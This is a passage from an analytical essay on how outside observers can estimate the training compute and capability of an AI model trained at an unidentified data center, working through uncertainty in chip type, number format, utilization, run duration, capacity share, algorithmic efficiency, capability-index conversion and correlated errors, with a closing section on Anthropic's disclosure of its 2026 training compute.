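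Even a published chip count can be ambiguous. A "GB200" contains two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 GB200s. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Someone who read this as 50,000 GB200s would count 100,000 B200s, twice as many as intended.

The number format used in training adds another factor of two to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's data center method assumes 8-bit training. Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, assumed 16-bit training for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai unless the developer stated otherwise, and they counted only one model in their sample as 8-bit (FP8). Both assumptions may be right for the companies they cover, but they are little help in estimating training compute at a site whose user is unknown.

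Training with 4-bit numbers is now a third option. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes it on chips with the same 16-bit peak as the example site's, 2.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The paper measures the rate of useful work as a percentage of that peak, which can exceed 100% with 4-bit arithmetic. An observer who treated the 16-bit peak as an upper limit could therefore underestimate a site's training compute.

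A wrong guess about the number format may cause a smaller error than the ratio of peak speeds suggests. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes software for training on consumer graphics cards, reports tests in which FP8 was only about 50% faster than BF16 for sufficiently large models, although its peak speed is typically twice as high. Converting numbers to FP8 takes time, and some parts of training don't benefit from it. If an observer assumed FP8 but the developer used BF16, the assumed peak would be too high by a factor of two, but the assumed utilization would probably be too low, so the estimate would be too high by a factor closer to 1.5.

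The example site's estimate assumes a single 90% factor of 2, or σ = 0.42, for chip type and format together. This roughly covers getting either the chip or the format wrong, but if both are wrong and the site runs H100s in BF16, the chips would be slower than the estimate by a factor of 3.5. The assumption also treats errors in both directions as equally likely, though most of the obvious alternatives would lower the estimate because the B200 in FP8 is a fairly fast combination.

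### Utilization

Epoch AI considers utilization of 0.3 to 0.5 typical for large distributed runs. This range is narrow, with each end a factor of 1.3 from the geometric mean, 0.39. If the range is a 90% interval, which Epoch AI doesn't claim, σ is 0.16 and utilization is the least uncertain input in the example site's calculation.

The range may be too high for some runs. Denain and Wu assumed an 80% interval of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. They chose these values partly because the H800 chips common in China have slower memory and connections than the H100. The interval corresponds to a median of 0.23 with a 90% factor of 1.7.

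For reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, Denain and Wu give one utilization range of 0.05–0.20 and another of 0.01–0.10. Much of the training time in this phase goes to generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. The phase can also occupy many chips, as in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips. If a developer spent a third of its chip-time on reinforcement learning at a utilization of 0.1 and the rest on pretraining at 0.4, the average utilization would be 0.3.

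Some of the disagreement is about which operations to count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again when needed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that when a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 256 GB200 chips, utilization was 26% if the repeated operations were excluded and 33% if they were included. Counters in the chips showed 34%. The results under the two definitions differ by a factor of 1.27, about the same as the factor between the middle of Epoch AI's typical range and either end. A limit on training compute would have to state whether repeated operations count, or a developer could be above the limit by one definition and below it by the other.

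### Duration

The best evidence on how long training runs last is about trends. Epoch AI used 38 leading language models to estimate that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. That interval is for the average growth rate and doesn't measure how far one run might be from the trend, so an observer can't use it as the error for a single site.

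The same analysis suggests an upper bound on how long a run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth their cost, because chips and methods keep improving and a developer that starts later with better ones can overtake one that started earlier. The age of the site can set a tighter bound, since a run there can't have started before the chips were in operation.

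The evidence on how long individual runs last comes only from particular cases. Epoch AI estimated an 80% interval of 90 to 165 days for OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5, based on its view that the run probably began in May and ended in September. This gives a 90% factor of about 1.5. The observer of the example site has no such dates, so the estimate uses a median of 90 days and a wider factor of 2, giving a range of 45 to 180 days. With that spread, a run has less than a 1% chance of lasting more than nine months. The 90-day median is a guess, though Newkirk and colleagues chose the same length for their hypothetical cluster because it was the rumored duration of commercial runs.

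### Capacity share

The little evidence available on capacity shares is for whole companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of Google's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that Meta's AI lab used between 33% and 80% of Meta's. These are 90% intervals, and they rest partly on guesswork, as Epoch AI acknowledges for some of the inputs to its models in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). They also cover everything a lab does, including serving users, so any one training run's share is smaller.

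Financial accounts also leave training compute uncertain. MiniMax had to disclose its spending on research compute in its prospectus when it went public. Denain and Wu estimated that 12.2% of that spending went to final training runs, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, or about a factor of 1.9 in either direction. The estimate excludes MiniMax's video models, whose training compute was especially hard to estimate.

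Meta's training runs give a rough idea of the share of a site's chips that a single run uses. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and announced two clusters of 24,000. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000, but the largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. If each run took place on one of these clusters, the share was 0.67 for Llama 3 405B and 0.32 for Behemoth. Epoch AI notes that Meta may never have used the whole 100,000-chip cluster for a full training run.

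The company using a site can also change without any visible sign. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. SpaceX has since signed deals to rent computing capacity to Google and Reflection AI too. An observer who assumed that one company used a whole campus could attribute a training run to the wrong developer or combine the work of several. The formula can also underestimate a run that a developer spreads over several data centers, because it counts only the part done at one site.

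For the example site, the run's share has a median of 0.3 and a 90% factor of 3, so the 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and includes both of Meta's figures. The log-normal distribution fits badly at the top, where it gives about a 4% chance that the run used more than the entire site.

An observer with more information can make a narrower estimate, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third-party estimate to conclude that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, again as an 80% interval. Together with the estimated duration, this gives the number of chip-days with a 90% factor of about 2. At the example site, the uncertainties in power, duration and share give a factor of 3.9 for chip-days, even if the observer knows the chip type.

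### Epoch AI's three confidence classes

Epoch AI also publishes error ranges for finished estimates of training compute. Its database of AI models puts each model in one of three classes, each defined by a 90% interval.

| Class | 90% factor | σ | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | About 3 | 0.67 | The developer reports the value, or reports enough to calculate it with at most a small assumption |
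| Likely | About 10 | 1.40 | Some details are ambiguous and could change the result by several times |
| Speculative | About 31 | 2.09 | Key inputs such as training time and hardware are unreported, and the analyst uses credible ranges |

An analyst chooses a model's confidence class based on which details are missing and how much they could change the estimate. If the developer reports everything except utilization, the estimate is still Confident, since Epoch AI considers the plausible range for utilization small. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100 chip, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix hardware. Those details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four, too much for the Confident class. GPT-4 is Speculative because its estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware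 and the length of the training run.

The classes are coarse, with widths set in round steps of half an order of magnitude. Each label describes whichever is least certain of the model's recorded training compute, parameter count and training dataset size. A model can therefore be labelled Speculative because nobody knows how much data it used, even if its training compute is better known.

### The example site's total

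Converting each width to a 90% factor and applying the square-root rule gives the following interval for the example site.

| Step | Median | 90% factor | 90% interval | σ | Basis for the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 300 MW | 1.54 | 195–462 MW | 0.26 | Documented: a factor of 1.4 for 80% of estimates |
| Utilization | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.31–0.52 | 0.16 | Documented typical range, assumed to be a 90% interval |
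| Chip type and number format | 2.4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s per MW | 2 | 1.2–4.8×10¹⁸ | 0.42 | Assumed |
| Duration | 90 days | 2 | 45–180 days | 0.42 | Assumed |
| Capacity share | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.67 | Assumed |
| Training compute, if errors are independent | 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP | 4.7 | 1.4×10²⁶ to 3.2×10²⁷ FLOP | 0.95 | Calculated |

The total isn't very sensitive to the smaller widths. Adding the overhead for other IT equipment would raise it from 4.74 to 4.78. Someone who distrusted the tuned cooling model and used a 90% factor of 2 for IT power would get 5.2.

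A factor of 4.7 falls between Epoch AI's Confident and Likely classes, although the evidence looks more like Speculative, since the observer has no report of the chips, the duration or the share. To reach the Speculative class's factor of 31, the logarithm of every factor in the table would have to be 2.2 times as large. The interval for duration would extend to about 415 days, well past the point where a run makes economic sense, and the share could be as low as 3%. These ranges seem too wide for a site with known cooling equipment. The Speculative class also has to cover models for which nobody has identified the data center.

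A wrong median could do more harm than a range that is slightly too narrow. If the utilization that Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining applied to the example site, the total factor would rise only from 4.7 to 5.1, but the median would fall from 6.7×10²⁶ to 3.8×10²⁶ FLOP. The same mistake would affect every other site for which the observer assumed a utilization of 0.4. It would make those estimates too high, as Anthropic disclosed that outsiders' guesses had generally been.

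## How much uncertainty does the step from compute to capability add?

Even if we knew the exact training compute, the capability of the example site's model would be uncertain, because developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute and keep improving their methods. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, accounts for both. For the example site, this step widens the 90% factor from 4.7 to about 7.

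*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a new method's efficiency gain as its compute-equivalent gain, f, where the new method needs only C ÷ f FLOP to match what an old method achieves with C. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "compute multiplier". In his example, quoted by Simon Willison, a multiplier of two lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million.

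Outsiders can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as a residual, the rise in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth. With this method, any error in the compute figures carries over into the efficiency estimate. An analyst who overestimates a model's training compute by a factor of two will underestimate its developer's efficiency by the same factor.

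### How fast does efficiency improve?

Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.5 to 60, largely because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5 a year. Gundlach and colleagues mention a critique by Whitfill (2025), who argues that the total could be about ten times too high. Spread over eleven years, an error of that size would lower the yearly gain only from a factor of 2.5 to 2.0.

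The estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, is about sixfold a year. It relies on the benchmark scores of finished models, so it also captures improvements made after pretraining. The underlying equation is

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

and the main analysis assumes that better methods raise only b. The gain is then the same for small and large training runs. If better methods also raise k, the gain depends on the size of the run.

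Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of such a dependence. They trained language models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and removed recent improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute a model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Relative to an older design called the LSTM, all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains. Even after adding improvements from other papers, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale over the whole period.

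They attribute most of the remainder to improvements that help more in larger runs. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found this effect negligible, but it relied on a statistical fit to published models rather than experiments. Training runs grew over the same years, so such a fit can't easily separate progress over time from the effect of scale. The experiments are uncertain too, because the researchers had to extrapolate from tiny models to runs many orders of magnitude larger.

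The gain a company measures from its new methods also depends on the scale at which it tests them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains and guesses how companies arrive at them. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3. If the company instead tried the new methods at last year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones might need only 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a gain of 2.5. An outside observer estimating the capability of a large new run needs the first figure.

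The highest estimates measure how quickly followers catch up. Between 2023 and 2025, the least compute needed to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, fell by a factor of about 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages across scores. Followers can train on the output of stronger models and already know that the result is possible, so these figures are weak evidence about a developer at the frontier.

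| Estimate | Gain per year | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | At most about 1.5 | Pretraining methods at small scale, 2012–2023 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.5 | Pretraining compute for equal performance, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 | Training compute for equal capability across many benchmarks |
| Rumors that Davidson mentions | 10 | Probably the newest model against last year's methods |
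| Cheapest model at each score | 16–60 | Followers against the first model to reach a score, 2023–2025 |

The sixfold figure suits the example site best because it covers finished models and includes gains after pretraining. The calculation assumes a 90% interval that extends a factor of 2 in either direction, which puts the yearly gain between threefold and twelvefold. That range includes the rumored tenfold gain but narrowly excludes the historical estimate for pretraining alone.

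### An uncertain rate compounds

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of gᵗ in t years. Raising a quantity to a power raises its 90% factor to the same power, so if the yearly gain has a 90% factor of k, the total gain has a 90% factor of kᵗ.

| Years since the reference model | Median gain | 90% factor | 90% interval | 90% factor if each year's error were independent |
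|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3–12 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 9–144 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 216 | 8 | 27–1,728 | 3.3 |

The last column applies the square-root rule, which is wrong here because it assumes that errors in different years partly cancel. An error in the average yearly gain repeats every year, so it compounds. If the true gain is a factor of 4 a year and the observer assumes 6, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 2.25 after two.

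The rate of capability growth may also change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later scores by a growing margin.

Using a recent reference model is the best way to limit this uncertainty. In the earlier example, the site's developer used methods three times as efficient as the reference model's, which is about seven months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year. Over seven months, uncertainty about that rate contributes a 90% factor of only 1.5.

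### Differences between developers

A yearly rate describes the field as a whole, but the example site belongs to one developer, who may be ahead of or behind the field. This gap can exist even if the reference model came out yesterday, and it doesn't grow with time the way an error in the rate does.

Little public evidence exists on how much uncertainty this step adds, since the leading companies keep both their compute and their methods secret. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, mostly drafted by an AI model, compares three older model families on a benchmark called HellaSwag. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found almost nothing in the Gopher paper that would obviously explain this. Since Gopher was the older model, the difference between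 developers outweighed two years of general progress. But the comparison uses only one benchmark, and people looking for a striking case tend to find one.

The example site's estimate uses a 90% factor of 3 for the developer's position relative to the field. If developers vary this much, about one pair in 70 will differ by a factor of ten or more.

The square-root rule combines the uncertainty factors of 4.7 for training compute, 1.5 for the yearly rate and 3 for the developer into a total factor of 7.0. The median effective compute is 2.0×10²⁷ FLOP, so the 90% interval runs from 2.9×10²⁶ to 1.4×10²⁸ FLOP. If the reference model were two years old, the total factor would be 10.5.

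### Models with the same loss can differ in capability

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show how much can change after pretraining. Both companies released their pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 40%.

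*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's curve in November and proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's curve. According to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, the two companies' numbers aren't comparable because each measures loss on its own code. Numbers for models from the same company can still be compared.

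The loss figures and Anthropic's index scores in the following table come from 机器之心's report on Anthropic's charts, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives the public index as Epoch AI published it in September 2026.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
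| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The three Claude models have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. GPT-4o and o1 differ by about 15 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores about 10 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

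Anthropic's index modifies Epoch AI's and relies mostly on Anthropic's own benchmarks. The two indexes aren't directly comparable, according to the online explainer *Epoch AI*. But their scores for these seven models agree to within about two points, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Kaplan notes that this stage doesn't affect loss, because loss is measured on the raw pretrained model. Reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length before answering, so capability depends partly on how much compute a user devotes to each question.

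A small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's capability. In an article written with Google DeepMind policy staff, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Adding even 10% to an estimate of total compute would have changed it by far less than any of the errors at the example site.

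Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. If the example site's run distilled a model that the company had trained elsewhere, the observer would see only the compute used for distillation and miss the larger amount used to train the teacher.

Pretraining still matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's curve that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from stages after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses but are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index. But pretraining improved again in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since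 February, about seven times the earlier rate of 0.022. OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.76 with the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Progress on capability indices hasn't sped up nearly as much as progress on loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, an evaluation organization, that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs. Whatever the cause, a formula that converted loss into index points in 2025 would have overpredicted 2026's capability gains.

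### From effective compute to index points

To turn an error in effective compute into an error on the index, the observer needs to know how many points a tenfold increase is worth. One way is to divide the frontier's yearly progress by the growth of effective compute. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year from September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, effective compute would grow about 25-fold a year, which makes a tenfold increase worth

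14 ÷ log₁₀(4.1 × 6) ≈ 10 points

The compute figure dates from 2024, and growth may have slowed since. If all progress had come from efficiency, a tenfold increase would be worth 18 points.

One way to check is to compare models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Meta trained the Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on the same amount of data, so the larger one took about ten times the compute, and it scores 15 points higher. Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family took nearly six times the compute and added only 3.5 points, which is equivalent to 4.6 points for a tenfold increase. Ten points per tenfold increase in compute is therefore a reasonable middle value, but 5 and 15 are both possible.

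Now suppose that the reference model for the example site took 2.0×10²⁶ FLOP and scored 160. Both numbers are invented. The site's effective compute is ten times as large, so the median estimate of its model's score is 170. The 90% factor of 7.0 becomes

10 × log₁₀(7.0) ≈ 8.5 points

in either direction. If a tenfold increase is worth only 5 points, the median is 165 and the error about 4 points. If it is worth 15, they are 175 and about 13.

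Index scores are also uncertain because they are estimated from a limited number of benchmarks. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3.2 points either way. If the reference model's score is equally uncertain, the example site's total error rises only from 8.5 to 9.1 points, for an interval from 161 to 179, so measuring the reference model better would barely reduce the total error.

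Separate intervals are less useful for comparing two models. For example, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores 3.5 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter version, which is less than the width of either model's interval. But both scores depend on the same benchmarks, so their errors are partly shared, and we can't tell from overlapping intervals how likely it is that one model is really better.

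Epoch AI changed its method on November 4, 2026, partly for this reason. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) describe the new uncertainty estimates as better justified and suitable for comparing models directly. A Bayesian model starts with plausible ranges for the unknown quantities and narrows them using the test results. The result is a probability distribution over all the scores together, which gives the chance that one model is ahead of another.

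The new intervals still depend on the analysts' choices, including how to handle perfect benchmark scores (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). A perfect score puts no upper limit on a model's ability, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement probably matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

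The two versions of the index also diverge at the top. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's version (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) and 179.4 on Anthropic's. This 5.4-point difference is larger than the 3.2 points from the published interval for Fable 5, and an interval calculated within one version can't account for differences between versions.

### From points to months

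Few readers know what nine index points mean, so it helps to restate an error as the time in which the frontier advances by the same amount. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G a year, an error of a factor of k is worth

months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln G

With G = 25, this gives months of frontier progress. With G = 6, it gives the time better methods alone would take to make up the difference, which is more relevant to a developer whose compute is capped.

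| Factor in effective compute | Index points | Months of frontier progress | Months of efficiency gains alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4.7 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 7.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.6 | 15 |

When the error in the reference score is included, the example site's model could be about eight months ahead of or behind the median estimate. The same-loss models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, differ by 10.5 points on Anthropic's index. At 14 points a year, that gap equals nine months of progress, and Anthropic released the models eight months apart. Improvements after pretraining therefore raised scores about as fast as the whole frontier advanced.

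An error expressed in months is easy to understand, but the same error in points equals fewer months when the frontier moves faster. Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so nine points took a year and a half. Recent progress has been faster. On Anthropic's index, the score of the company's best generally released model rose from 169.9 in June 2026 to 179.4 in November, or about 23 points a year. At that rate, the example site's nine-point error equals less than five months of progress.

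These conversions also define the frontier by released models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of about six months, almost as large as the whole error at the example site. A data center's newest model may well be internal, so an observer who gives the result in months should state that the comparison is with public models.

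## What changes when the errors are not independent?

The example site's totals, a 90% factor of 4.7 for training compute and 7.0 for effective compute, depend on the errors in the separate steps being independent, which they probably aren't. An observer who is wrong about which company uses the site may also be wrong about its chips, its number format and the share of its capacity that goes to one run. If those errors all push the estimate in the same direction, they can't cancel, and the uncertainty is larger than the square-root rule gives.

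### Adding correlation to the formula

The square-root rule came from the identity (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, where a and b are the errors in the logarithms of two inputs. The last term averages zero when the errors are independent. Otherwise its average is 2ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ is the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two errors move together. For two multiplied inputs this gives

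σ_total² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

With more inputs, each pair adds its own term of the form 2ρσσ. The example site's training compute has five steps and therefore ten pairs. If every pair has the same correlation, the formula simplifies to

σ_total² = (1 − ρ) × (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) + ρ × (σ₁ + … + σₙ)²

The five squared log spreads add up to 0.90, and the square of the summed log spreads is 3.74.

| Correlation between every pair | Total σ | 90% factor | 90% interval for training compute |
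|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 3.3×10²⁶ to 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 0 | 0.95 | 4.7 | 1.4×10²⁶ to 3.2×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 6.0 | 1.1×10²⁶ to 4.0×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 8.8 | 7.6×10²⁵ to 5.9×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 12 | 5.5×10²⁵ to 8.2×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 1 | 1.93 | 24 | 2.8×10²⁵ to 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP |

If the errors are perfectly correlated, all five inputs reach the ends of their intervals together, so the total factor is 1.54 × 1.3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24. Multiplying the ends of the intervals badly overstated the error for independent steps, but it is correct in this one case. At the other extreme, five errors can't all have a correlation below −0.25 with each other, because two errors that are each opposite to a third tend to agree.

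A correlation of 0.3, assumed here to show the size of the effect, is weak. It would arise if a common cause accounted for 30% of each step's squared log spread and the rest were independent. Yet it nearly doubles the 90% factor, because the ten pairs of steps together add 0.85 to the squared spread, almost as much as the five steps contribute on their own.

Correlations matter most between the steps with the widest error ranges. If only duration and capacity share were correlated, at 0.5, the total factor would rise from 4.7 to 6.0. The same correlation between IT power and utilization would raise it only to 4.9. The correlation between duration and share could be positive or negative. A developer that gives priority to one run may give it both more chips and more time, but a developer that plans a fixed amount of training will finish sooner if it uses more chips. A correlation of −0.5 between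 duration and share would lower the total factor to 3.6.

### When errors cancel

Errors are often negatively correlated because the observer knows a total better than its parts. Suppose an observer estimates the number of chips at a site and the power per chip, each with a 90% factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, their product, total chip power, has a factor of 1.45. If the observer instead adjusts both estimates to fit a meter reading of the site's power, overestimating the power per chip means underestimating the number of chips. With a correlation of −0.8, the product's factor falls to 1.18, and with a perfect meter it falls to 1. The number of chips is still uncertain by a factor of 1.3, because the meter measures only the product.

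Training compute depends on the number of chips times their speed, so a power measurement helps less in estimating it, but some of the error still cancels. Mistaking H100s for B200s at a site of known power therefore overstates computing capacity by a factor of only 1.76. If the observer had learned the number of chips from a company statement instead, the same mistake would overstate capacity by the full difference in speed, a factor of 2.53.

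The formula for training compute multiplies by chip speed and divides by power per chip. Faster chips generally draw more power, and this positive correlation narrows the range of the result, whereas it would widen the range if both quantities were multiplied. The example site's calculation avoids estimating the correlation by treating computing speed per megawatt as a single step. This is often the easiest way to handle two strongly dependent inputs, provided the observer can judge the error of the combination directly.

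Errors can cancel in a similar way in the step from compute to capability, because of how efficiency is estimated. Outsiders who overestimate the training compute of a developer's earlier models will underestimate the developer's algorithmic efficiency. If they make the same mistake about the next model's compute, the two errors cancel in effective compute, and the capability estimate can be right even though both inputs are wrong. For the example site, a correlation of −0.3 between the errors in training compute and in the developer's efficiency would reduce the 90% factor for effective compute from 7.0 to 5.3.

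### Errors shared by many sites

An observer may want the total for a whole company or country. Estimating more sites averages out mistakes that are peculiar to each one, such as a miscounted cooling fan, but it doesn't help with a wrong assumption that the observer applies everywhere. For N equal sites,

σ² = σ_shared² + σ_independent² ÷ N

Take a shared error with a 90% factor of 1.5 and independent errors with a factor of 2 at each site.

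| Number of sites | 90% factor for the total | Part of the squared spread due to the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.77 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 63% |
| 20 | 1.54 | 87% |
| 100 | 1.51 | 97% |

The factor never falls below 1.5, however many sites the observer adds. Going from 20 sites to 100 takes five times as much work and lowers the factor by only 0.03. The correlation between the errors at any two of these sites is just 0.25, so someone who compared a few estimates with the truth might easily miss it.

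The formula is exact for the average of the logarithms and close enough for the total in this example, where a more accurate calculation gives 1.55 for 20 sites. When the independent errors are larger, exp(σ_independent²) − 1 should replace σ_independent² in the second term. Twenty copies of the example site would have a combined factor of about 1.6 if all their errors were independent, and about 2.3 if the errors in chip type, number format and utilization were the same at every site.

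Large sites also reduce the benefit of averaging. If one site has half of the total capacity and 19 equal sites have the other half, the independent errors average out only as well as they would over 3.8 equal sites. The combined factor in the table's example would rise from 1.54 to 1.71.

Shared errors matter less in comparisons because they cancel in a ratio. An observer comparing the capacity of two sites can ignore the shared factor of 1.5. The ratio has a 90% factor of 2.7, compared with 3.1 if all the errors were treated as independent.

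A series of estimates by Vladimir Nesov, the forum commenter who revised a guess about the Claude Opus 4 models, shows both effects. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026) estimates the pretraining compute of each year's largest model, assuming three months of training at 40% utilization throughout. It also assumes FP8 for every model after GPT-4, whose A100 chips don't support it. The estimates are 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP for 2023, 2×10²⁶ for 2024 and 1.3×10²⁷ for 2026.

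An error cancels out of the growth between two estimates only if it affects both in the same proportion. If developers had in fact trained in BF16, the figures for 2024 and 2026 would both be too high by a factor of two, but the growth between them would still be 6.5-fold. Growth from 2023 to 2024 would fall from 9.5-fold to 4.8-fold, because only the 2024 figure contains the error. The growth estimate would be wrong again in 2029, when Nesov expects the largest model to train on Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16.

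### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The disclosure gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates, which had generally been too high. According to backslashN, Kaplan's post adds that many of the models took considerably less, and Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Outsiders cannot calculate how large their errors were without model names or actual values.

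The direction of the errors is informative, though. If outsiders' estimates were right on average and their errors independent, about half would be too high, and the chance of at least nine out of ten being too high would be about 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, every number of overestimates from zero to ten is equally likely, so the chance of nine or more is 18%. Anthropic didn't say how many estimates it had in mind, but a shared cause explains consistent errors in one direction much more easily than chance does.

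Outsiders had also guessed too high before. Willison (2025) quotes a correction that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, made after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, which may have encouraged outsiders to guess high again.

Nesov's response to the disclosure shows how one new fact can change several inputs. Nesov switched to BF16 and halved the assumed hardware, which cut the guess for the Opus 4 models to a quarter of the earlier 3×10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates also had to fit what was publicly known about Anthropic's profit margins, which brought in two more inputs.

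Training takes roughly six FLOP for each token (a word fragment in the training data) and each active parameter, meaning a parameter that the model uses for that token. If N is the number of active parameters and r the number of training tokens per active parameter, then

C ≈ 6 × r × N²

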